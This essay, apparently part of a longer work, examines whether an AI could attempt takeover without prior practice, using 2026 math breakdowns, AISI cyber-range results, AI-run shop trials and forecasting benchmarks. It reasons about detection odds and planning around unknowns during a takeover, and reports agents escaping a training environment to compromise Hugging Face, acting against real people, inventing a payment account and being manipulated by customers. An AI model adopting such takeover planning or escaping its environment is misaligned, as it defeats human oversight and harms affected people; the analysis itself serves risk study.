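Before it plays the game, a model like Astra has already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The results therefore show that a model can get most of its experience in advance, on other things, and then need very little in the new environment, not that AI needs less experience overall. This finding is the best answer so far to Reed, who doubts that an AI could make up for missing practice by learning extremely fast once it meets the real world.

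Efficient learning is a weaker answer to titotal's worry that experiments would expose a plot, because the risk of exposure depends on how many experiments the plot needs. In a game, an agent can learn what a key does in one move. A test of how a government responds to a threat might take months, and the result could have several explanations. If a person would need two hundred such tests, an AI that learned twice as efficiently would still need a hundred.

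## New results in mathematics and computer security, where an agent can check its own work

The ARC-AGI-3 games were new to the models, but the games' designers knew the answers. In 2026, AI systems also solved problems that no one had solved before, and those results are the hardest to reconcile with the no-practice objection. The clearest examples come from mathematics and computer security, where an agent can check its own work on many tasks.

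### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a flat surface. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*.

Erdős increased the number of pairs exactly 1 apart by shrinking the grid. If neighbouring points start 1 apart, each point away from the edges has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes all those distances 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs. Larger grids contain distances that occur in even more ways, and by choosing the best distance for each grid, Erdős reached about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that this must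 happen for every arrangement of points, and most experts believed him.

In May 2026, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs exactly one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Erdős had thought this impossible. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, *n*^0.014 is only about 1.2, but it grows without limit as *n* increases.

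The model started from a familiar description of the grid, in which each point corresponds to a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. These numbers have their own arithmetic and primes, which determine which distances occur often. There are many richer number systems of this kind, called number fields. The whole numbers of such a system form a regular grid in a space with many dimensions. The model took the part of that grid inside a box and kept one coordinate of each point, which gives a point on the plane. If two of the original points differ by a number that has length 1 in every coordinate, the resulting points are one unit apart.

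The construction therefore needs number systems with very many numbers of length 1. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces the main tools to earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument to produce numbers with special properties. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build endless sequences of ever larger number systems while keeping one crucial measure of their complexity under control. Later mathematicians had found such sequences in which chosen primes split into many factors, as the construction also requires.

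The new step was to keep the box the same size and let the number system grow. The natural approach is instead to choose one number system and take more and more of its points. Sawin explains that this gives Erdős's old bound whichever system you choose, so a mathematician who tried it would see no reason to think that changing the system could help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the paper's nine contributors, had once looked for a counterexample of roughly this kind. He thought of letting the systems grow, but found the idea intimidating and made no progress.

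Of the four grades of novelty, this is a new combination of known skills, at a very high level. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model invented nothing fundamentally new, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Arul Shankar, who also contributed to the paper, thinks it shows that models can have original and ingenious ideas. Both views can be right if noticing that old tools fit a problem nobody had used them on counts as an original idea.

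### How many attempts it took

The model was general-purpose. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or given it a harness for searching through proof strategies. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. OpenAI then asked outside mathematicians to check it. One of them, Daniel Litt, says he soon convinced himself it was correct. The nine contributors also published a simpler version, only a few pages long.

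In a footnote, Alon and colleagues report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", before people worked with another OpenAI system to improve the writing. Shankar read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, mostly in search of a counterexample, and dropped them until it reached the one that worked. Then it built the proof methodically. Because the model made many attempts within that single session, the result may be weaker evidence against the no-practice objection than it first seems.

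OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's questions, and did not say in the announcement how many there were or how many the model failed to solve. Litt observes that the best mathematics AI has produced on its own has come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor, warns that we cannot learn from one success how often an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

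This selection matters for the no-practice objection because an AI that wanted to take over would have one problem to solve and could not swap it for an easier one. Suppose a model tries 300 open problems and solves three. The solutions are real, and each may be brilliant, but the model's chance of solving a particular problem that someone picked beforehand was about 1%.

Failed attempts on the way to a solution are easier to see in a second system, *Stellar Colosseum*, a harness in which many agents work on a research problem together. After OpenAI's announcement, its developers gave it the unit distance problem, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with no internet access. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that the agents worked for 15 rounds, and that the harness passed partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. The agents ended with a 22-page draft that had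 the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. The developers already knew that the conjecture was false, so they had a better reason to keep going than anyone had before May. Even so, the run looks much more like practice than like a single inspired guess.

### A map that sends three points to one

The Jacobian conjecture had been open since 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close together never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points land on the same spot, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map can undo the first.

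A spiral staircase shows why this isn't obvious. Seen from above, a climber moves to a new spot with each step, but after a full turn she is back where she started. The conjecture implies that a polynomial map with a constant determinant can never send two points to the same place in this way.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that one does. He had used the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. The map turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three new numbers. If *u* stands for 1 + *xy*, they are:

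- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The counterexample maps (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this by hand in a few minutes, and longer algebra shows that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Others published a version for Lean, another proof checker, on the day of the announcement.

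Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in the blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). For a map this complicated, the determinant would normally have about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point. All of them have to cancel, but the map has far fewer coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks brute force would be very unlikely to find it.

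He also explains how the map works, using an operation from school algebra. For example, multiplying *t* − 1 by the quadratic (*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) gives a cubic. Multiplying *t* − 2 by (*t* − 1)(*t* − 3), or *t* − 3 by (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2), gives the same cubic, so three different inputs have one output. But a slight change to the input moves the numbers 1, 2 and 3 only slightly, so it can't turn one of these pairs into another. Multiplication therefore gives nearby inputs different outputs but some distant inputs the same output, like the staircase.

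The counterexample needs three inputs and three outputs, but a linear expression and a quadratic together have five coefficients, and a cubic has four. Tao describes a way to reduce both counts to three so that the inputs still behave like ordinary three-dimensional space. He can verify by calculation that this works, but he says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

This explanation of the new map uses old ideas, but mathematicians worked it out after seeing the map, so it doesn't show whether Fable combined the same ideas or found the map another way. There also seems to be no public count of Fable's attempts. Mathematicians quickly built on the answer. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) dates the first infinite family of further counterexamples to the day after the announcement, and then gives a method that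 works in every dimension above two. For Fable, the difficulty lay in finding a map that everyone would immediately recognise as a counterexample.

### Failing in private

A failed attempt at a proof uses only computing time. No one else needs to see it, and it doesn't make the theorem harder to prove. An agent can therefore practise a proof as many times as its computing time allows, and show people only the attempt that worked.

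Suppose each attempt at a problem has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^*N*, which is 63% for a thousand attempts and over 99% for five thousand. As the calculation by Mehta and colleagues implied, trial-and-error training can hardly improve a skill when attempts succeed so rarely. But an agent that can check its work privately can still publish a correct result, because it needs to succeed only once and can tell when it has. Without a check, it could not tell which of its attempts had succeeded.

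However, more attempts can't always replace insight. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal and contributed to the remarks on the unit distance problem, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints fit in *k* bits (zeros and ones), an expert without them could instead try all 2^*k* possibilities. Ten bits would take about a thousand attempts, which is easy for an AI, but forty bits would take about a trillion.

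Gowers guesses that the hints an expert would need for the unit distance problem are fairly short. An expert could get far after being told to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid and use number systems of increasing size. The hint to look for a counterexample is more useful than it seems, because Gowers had thought about the problem himself and never considered that the conjecture might be false. An AI has time to explore a possibility that looks unlikely. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, likewise attributes the AI's success to enormous patience and knowledge of a vast range of techniques.

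Wood thinks the paper's contributors would have found a counterexample if someone had gathered them a month earlier and asked them to look for one. They had the skills, but no reason to choose this problem or to expect a counterexample. An agent that can fail privately and loses little by being wrong doesn't need a strong reason to try.

Gowers at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that it had disproved it. A proof seemed to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He did not expect the relief to last, and bet that AI would soon produce solutions that people would struggle to explain away. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, appeared, as did AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture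 about the limits of computation. Nobody can attribute such proofs to one lucky example, and they show that AI can combine ideas at great depth. But an agent can check a long proof in private, just as it can check a counterexample, so these results leave open how well AI would do if it could not check its work.

### A network with no planted way in

An agent has less privacy when working on computer security than on mathematics. It can test software on its own machine, but once it acts on somebody else's network, the owners may notice.

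The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks to measure how well models can break into them. Experts estimated that a skilled person would need about 20 hours to complete an earlier network, The Last Ones. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately left a way through.

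On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from a much harder network, Zero Energy, which represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this network had stronger security and no planted way in. The institute spent five months building it with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

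Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, said that he and his colleagues had expected the network to remain secure for much longer.

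Twelve successes out of twelve suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds, but don't prove that it always does. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time.

These results bear on composite tasks because the models received a goal but no instructions for reaching it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, combined what they had learned about different parts of the network, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its earlier networks. Constantin adds that the institute thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for computer security. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can earn that rating by devising a new strategy against a well-defended target and carrying it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. Within computer security, this is close to the ability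 that people who raise the no-practice objection doubt an AI would have.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many ways in which the conditions were easier than real ones. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse such work. Software on the simulated computers looked for threats automatically, but no person or AI was on duty to respond. A setup error also gave the models better initial access than the designers intended. The network was small, had no real users and lacked some recent security updates, and the goal was narrow. But the institute noted that a better harness, a larger budget or some human guidance might have improved the results.

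The lack of defenders matters most for the no-practice objection. During 15 hours on the network, a model could try something, see it fail and try something else without being locked out. If a security team had been watching, and each of 50 conspicuous actions had a 2% chance of giving the model away, it would get through all 50 unnoticed only 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Real defenders might do much better or worse, but even fairly inattentive ones would limit the model to a few mistakes instead of many.

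On real products, GPT-6 Astra also did much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but it fell far short of its perfect record on the simulated network. Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, asked it to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the most difficult group. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% of the challenges in each of the first three groups and none in the last.

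Agents have also reached real systems without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a training environment and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations.

### Known parts or plentiful feedback

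People who reject the no-practice objection can take these results as confirmation. No model had practised disproving Erdős's conjecture, because nobody knew it was false, and no model had practised on Zero Energy. In each case a general-purpose model took methods it had learned elsewhere, found a combination that suited the problem and carried it through.

A defender of the objection can answer that the models did practise, during the attempt itself. They could fail repeatedly without serious consequences, and they got clear feedback each time. Reed had already made an exception for programming, and mathematics is even easier to practise. On this view, the successes of 2026 show how far AI can go when feedback is plentiful, but not how it would do when feedback is scarce, as it often is in tasks that depend on how people will react.

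The second side is right that feedback was plentiful, but that can't be the whole explanation. An agent that can check its ideas still has to come up with a good one. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same network and the same kind of feedback, and never got in. The newer models must have been better at working out what to try, and that ability might also help them where they have fewer attempts.

How much it would help is harder to say, because AISI changed the model and kept the feedback the same. Keeping the model the same and reducing the feedback would tell us more about the objection. If AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy again and ended each run at the first alarm a competent security team would have noticed, any drop from 12 out of 12 would show how much the model had depended on being allowed to fail.

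## Tasks that turn on people and on facts no one has recorded

An agent that runs a shop can't check most of its decisions on its own. It learns whether a price was right by seeing whether people buy, and some of those people may be trying to cheat it. A takeover would depend far more on how people react, but running a shop tests an AI on some of the same difficulties.

### Claudius the shopkeeper

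In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs stocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

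Claudius had many of a shopkeeper's separate skills. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It reordered goods that were running low and started an advance-order service when an employee suggested one. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a fridge where staff could take the same drink for free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told people to send their payments to an account it had made up.

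Claudius's worst loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others soon wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up its costs and offered the cubes for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods.

Claudius got plenty of real practice in the shop but learned little. One employee asked why staff got a 25% discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

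So experience isn't enough if the agent can't retain what it learns. Anthropic blamed weak memory, a lack of proper business tools and the model's training as a helpful assistant, which probably made it too eager to say yes. If that last explanation is right, a skill did carry over from training to the shop. The habit of pleasing people, which is useful in an assistant, did harm there because the job involved haggling.

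### Where the improvement came from

The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went much better. Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 ran the business, which expanded to New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, keep records on its customers and collect payment before ordering. Money-losing weeks largely disappeared.

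Anthropic had not trained a model to run a shop, so the gain did not come from the kind of practice described in the objection's first premise. Nobody can say how much came from better models and how much from better tools, because Anthropic changed both and kept adjusting the setup. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple rule that Claudius had to research a product's price and delivery time before promising either. Some of the improvement also came from customers growing tired of asking for discounts.

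A second agent, which Anthropic appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. This supports the suspicion that a hundred first attempts by one AI would share their mistakes.

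Anthropic's staff did learn from practice, though, by watching Claudius fail and writing the lessons into its instructions and tools. After a failed takeover, nobody would do this for the AI. It might prepare tools for itself beforehand, but the founders of Andon Labs said in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that they had found models very bad at working out which tools they need. A model that has to build its own inventory system tends to produce something elaborate instead of starting small and improving it.

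### Customers with bad intentions

Even in the second phase, Claudius was easy to fool. An employee told it, without any evidence, that his whole department had voted on a name for the new chief executive. Claudius accepted this, mistook the vote on a name for an election, and announced that a man called Mihir now ran the business.

Another employee proposed a contract that would fix a price in advance for onions in January. Claudius and its boss were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The model had very probably read about this public law in training, but that didn't help because nothing prompted it to check whether the deal was legal.

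Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal journalists test the agent. They manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

A newer agent called Vendo resisted this sort of pressure better. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break it while it bought supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and turned down a request that came with a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But when it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything in a rush the night before the conference.

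Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that he doubts people could now run the original vending machine much better than AI. That is a large improvement in about a year, on the task where Andon Labs had spent the longest finding out what goes wrong.

### A café and a shop that pay rent

Petersson added that agents do better when the business is simpler, and his company's later ventures support this. In April 2026 Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, opened a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. It handled much of the preparation well. It turned the lease into a list of tasks in order of urgency, arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor tables and hired two baristas. It could also bargain. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that one customer paid Mona $952 for 300 coffees to give away and a start-up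 paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

The daily work went worse. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that weren't needed for any dish. An Andon Labs staff member suspected that Mona forgot old orders because they had dropped out of the text the model could see. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

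Gemini spent about $15,000 with suppliers while running a Stockholm café and took in $9,000, according to a talk at the conference AI Engineer (2026). Andon Labs then replaced it with one of OpenAI's GPT models, and the results improved modestly. In November, however, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

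Luna, the Claude-based agent that manages Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, has had similar trouble. Slashdot reports that it started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left after five months. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. It also dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote.

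These losses are only weak evidence that the AI managed badly, because many new cafés and shops with human managers also lose money, and Andon Labs had no such business for comparison. A better harness might also stop the AI from forgetting old orders, just as preserving a model's reasoning improved its scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Opening the café involves permits and job adverts, which follow procedures that thousands of people have described in writing, but running it well depends on what is in this kitchen and what these customers want, which the agent has to find out for itself. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other founder, thinks Luna can do each of a shopkeeper's tasks separately but may lack some strategic ability that would make the shop profitable.

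An agent could practise in a simulated shop first. Andon Labs has built one, in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The company estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that even the top models earn a small fraction of that.

In an early version of the simulation, a Claude model decided to close the business, found that it was still paying a $2 daily fee, and reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Nobody had programmed a reply from the FBI, and the model's messages grew more and more frantic. Latent Space's notes on the interview call real humans "out of distribution" for agents used to simulations.

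### Opponents who adapt

Games help show when practice against simulated opponents carries over to real ones. In 2019 Pluribus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em. It learned by playing against copies of itself, without studying any human games. Its strategy was hard for anyone to exploit, so it didn't need to understand its opponents.

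Training by self-play had mixed results in Diplomacy, a board game about a war between seven countries. A player needs allies, so has to behave in ways the others recognise and trust. In 2021 researchers at Facebook trained a program entirely against itself, in a version of the game without conversation. It became superhuman in games with two countries. In games with all seven, it developed its own conventions and did poorly among programs that had learned from human games.

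A later program, Cicero, also learned from tens of thousands of human games, including the players' messages. In 2022 it entered an online league, where it negotiated with people who didn't know it was a machine. It scored more than twice the human average over 40 games.

All three programs had trained on the game they played. In experiments published in 2025, Elif Akata and colleagues tested language models without such training. In one game, two players both gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one, so the obvious solution is to take turns. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred even when its partner alternated. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move before choosing. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failure is weak evidence about the best models today. The remedy is more interesting because it involved no extra practice,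 only getting the model to use a pattern it could already detect.

If a takeover required people's cooperation, it would resemble Diplomacy more than poker, and an AI that rehearsed only against copies of itself might learn mainly how to deal with copies. Language models are better placed than the 2021 program because they have read a lot about how people behave. Cicero's results suggest that records of human behaviour help a great deal. But Cicero's opponents were playing a familiar game with fixed rules, while people who discovered a takeover attempt would be in an unfamiliar situation without fixed rules.

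### Forecasting events

An AI that can't rehearse with people might still predict what they will do. ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models and people to forecast events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. An 80% forecast of rain scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

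In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101, after adjusting for question difficulty. Lower scores are better. If models kept improving at the same rate, the institute expected them to match the superforecasters in about November 2026, though plausible dates ran into 2028.

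Matching the best human forecasters would help an AI take over less than it might seem, because even their accuracy would be too low for a plan that couldn't tolerate a wrong guess. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who was always 91% sure would have an average Brier score of about 0.08, and one who was always 89% sure would average about 0.10. A plan that needed ten independent forecasts of this kind to come true would work 39% of the time with the first forecaster and 31% with the second.

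Many of the questions also have a useful historical record, such as how often a price has risen over a similar period. Nobody has a comparable record for a takeover, including the people who would try to stop one, so the shortage of precedent makes the outcome less certain without clearly favouring either side.

### What nobody wrote down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but can't fully put into words. A skilled cyclist, for example, may be unable to explain how she stays upright.

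Tacit knowledge matters in science as well. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. He found none that had succeeded from published descriptions alone. The groups that got one working had been in touch with people who already had one. Some of what they picked up could have gone into the articles, but the authors hadn't realised it mattered. An AI might obtain that sort of detail by asking good questions or watching people work, but it would have more trouble with a manual skill that people can't put into words.

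Existing records can also imply things that nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two groups of medical papers whose authors seemed unaware of one another. One group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other that blood is unusually thick in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn cold and numb. Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients. An AI that has read millions of papers should be very good at making such connections, but doctors still needed the trial to learn which patients the treatment helped.

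Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. titotal argues that it could not deduce the theory from so little. Three frames can't even show that the apple's acceleration is constant, because any three heights at three different moments fit some constant acceleration. titotal also points out that an AI with internet access could look the theory up, so the practical question is what it could work out from the known laws of physics.

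titotal's own field provides an example. The band gap is a property of a material that determines, among other things, the colour of an LED light. One quick method of calculating it is often wrong by a factor of two. A better one would take about two years for a material with 1,000 electrons to track, where the quick method takes 16 hours, and it still misses by 7% to 11% for some simple materials. A cleverer AI might find a better method. It would still be unable to calculate the band gap of a particular lump of silicon without knowing the lump's temperature and impurities.

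No amount of computation can supply a fact that has left no trace in the data. In one version of titotal's password example, the AI finds a note saying that the password is the name of somebody's first cat. Someone outside the family had named the cat before they got it, so the AI would have to work out what name a stranger liked twenty years ago.

Calculation can still reduce the number of experiments needed, and with it the risk of being detected. Physicists, for example, use rough simulations to discard most candidates for a new material, then make and test the few that remain.

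### A model that knows nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of how far reasoning can go beyond existing records. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

The theory suits the test because much of what Einstein needed was already in print. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein had published the idea that, in a small enough region, gravity and acceleration have the same effects. General relativity didn't require many new experiments, unlike quantum mechanics, which juggins uses as an example.

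In 1911 Einstein also used his incomplete theory to calculate how far the Sun's gravity should bend starlight, and got about half the correct figure. Astronomers travelled to Russia to measure the effect during an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War stopped the German team and clouds blocked the American team's view. In 1915, still without a measurement, Einstein corrected the figure by finishing his theory, four years before anyone confirmed it.

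An AI that passed Hassabis's test would show that it could make a great discovery from existing evidence. That would seriously weaken the claim that radically new ideas always require practice. But it wouldn't show how the AI would do when the evidence wasn't there.

Researchers have trained models on old texts, but these models are far smaller than the leading modern ones. A team in Zurich and Cologne built a family of models with 4 billion weights each, and the one with the earliest cutoff learned only from texts up to 1913. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that learned from English writing published before 1931. They showed it a few short programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked it to write others. It sometimes wrote correct programs, but these were either very simple or small changes to the examples.

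This falls far short of general relativity, but the model clearly did something that didn't exist when people wrote its training texts. However, it had examples to work from, which an AI attempting the first takeover would not have. Such tests need care because a modern preface or a misdated book can add later knowledge to the training data.

### Planning around the gaps

People on both sides can agree that an AI could not learn some facts and still disagree about whether it would need them. titotal examined one well-known takeover scenario and estimated an above 99% chance that at least one of its steps could not be worked out by calculation. But titotal did not conclude that world domination was impossible, partly because an AI that saw the difficulty would choose a different plan.

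An AI might plan around many technical unknowns without resolving them, just as a couple can hire a marquee for an outdoor wedding without knowing whether it will rain. For example, an AI that couldn't make its own chips could keep the people who can.

But the couple's precaution means paying for a marquee they may not use, and an AI that prepared for every possibility would need more time and resources, which would give people more to notice. The AI would find it even harder to avoid unknowns about people, because the whole aim of a takeover is to control them. Large groups are often more predictable than individuals. A supermarket manager can't say what one customer will buy, but she knows roughly how much milk she will sell on Saturday because she has seen the sales from hundreds of earlier Saturdays. No AI has a similar record of how a population responds to an attempted takeover.

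This difficulty would shrink in the heavily automated world that the reply to Ball describes. Until then, a plan would have to work under a wide range of possible reactions, and the AI would have to judge that range correctly without having seen any of those reactions.

It would also have to notice what it didn't know. Mona could easily have asked the baristas whether the café had a stove before ordering 120 eggs.

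## Success on a single attempt, and knowing in advance that it will come

A company can make good use of an agent that succeeds half the time, because it can discard the failures and run the agent again. An AI attempting a takeover would have one attempt at one task. Its record on other tasks would be some evidence of its chances, but a good average doesn't imply a high chance of success on a particular occasion.

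### How long a task AI can handle

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve that gives an agent's chance of success at each task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The agent usually works several times faster than the skilled person.

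In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR's estimated time horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. For Claude Opus 4.6, six months later, METR first estimated 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

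The 50% figures are uncertain too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a later estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible error in the human times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 27-hour figure between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of that analysis, so the trend is more certain than the horizons themselves.

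### A constant chance of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to estimate an agent's success rate at one task length from its rate at another. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need, and it completes half of all 27-hour tasks, then it completes a quarter of 54-hour tasks, because it has to get through 27 hours twice. Ord compares this to radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon (here, 27 hours) as the half-life.

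If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t ÷ T)

To find the length at which the chance is *p*, set S(t) equal to *p* and take logarithms:

t = T × ln(p) ÷ ln(1/2)

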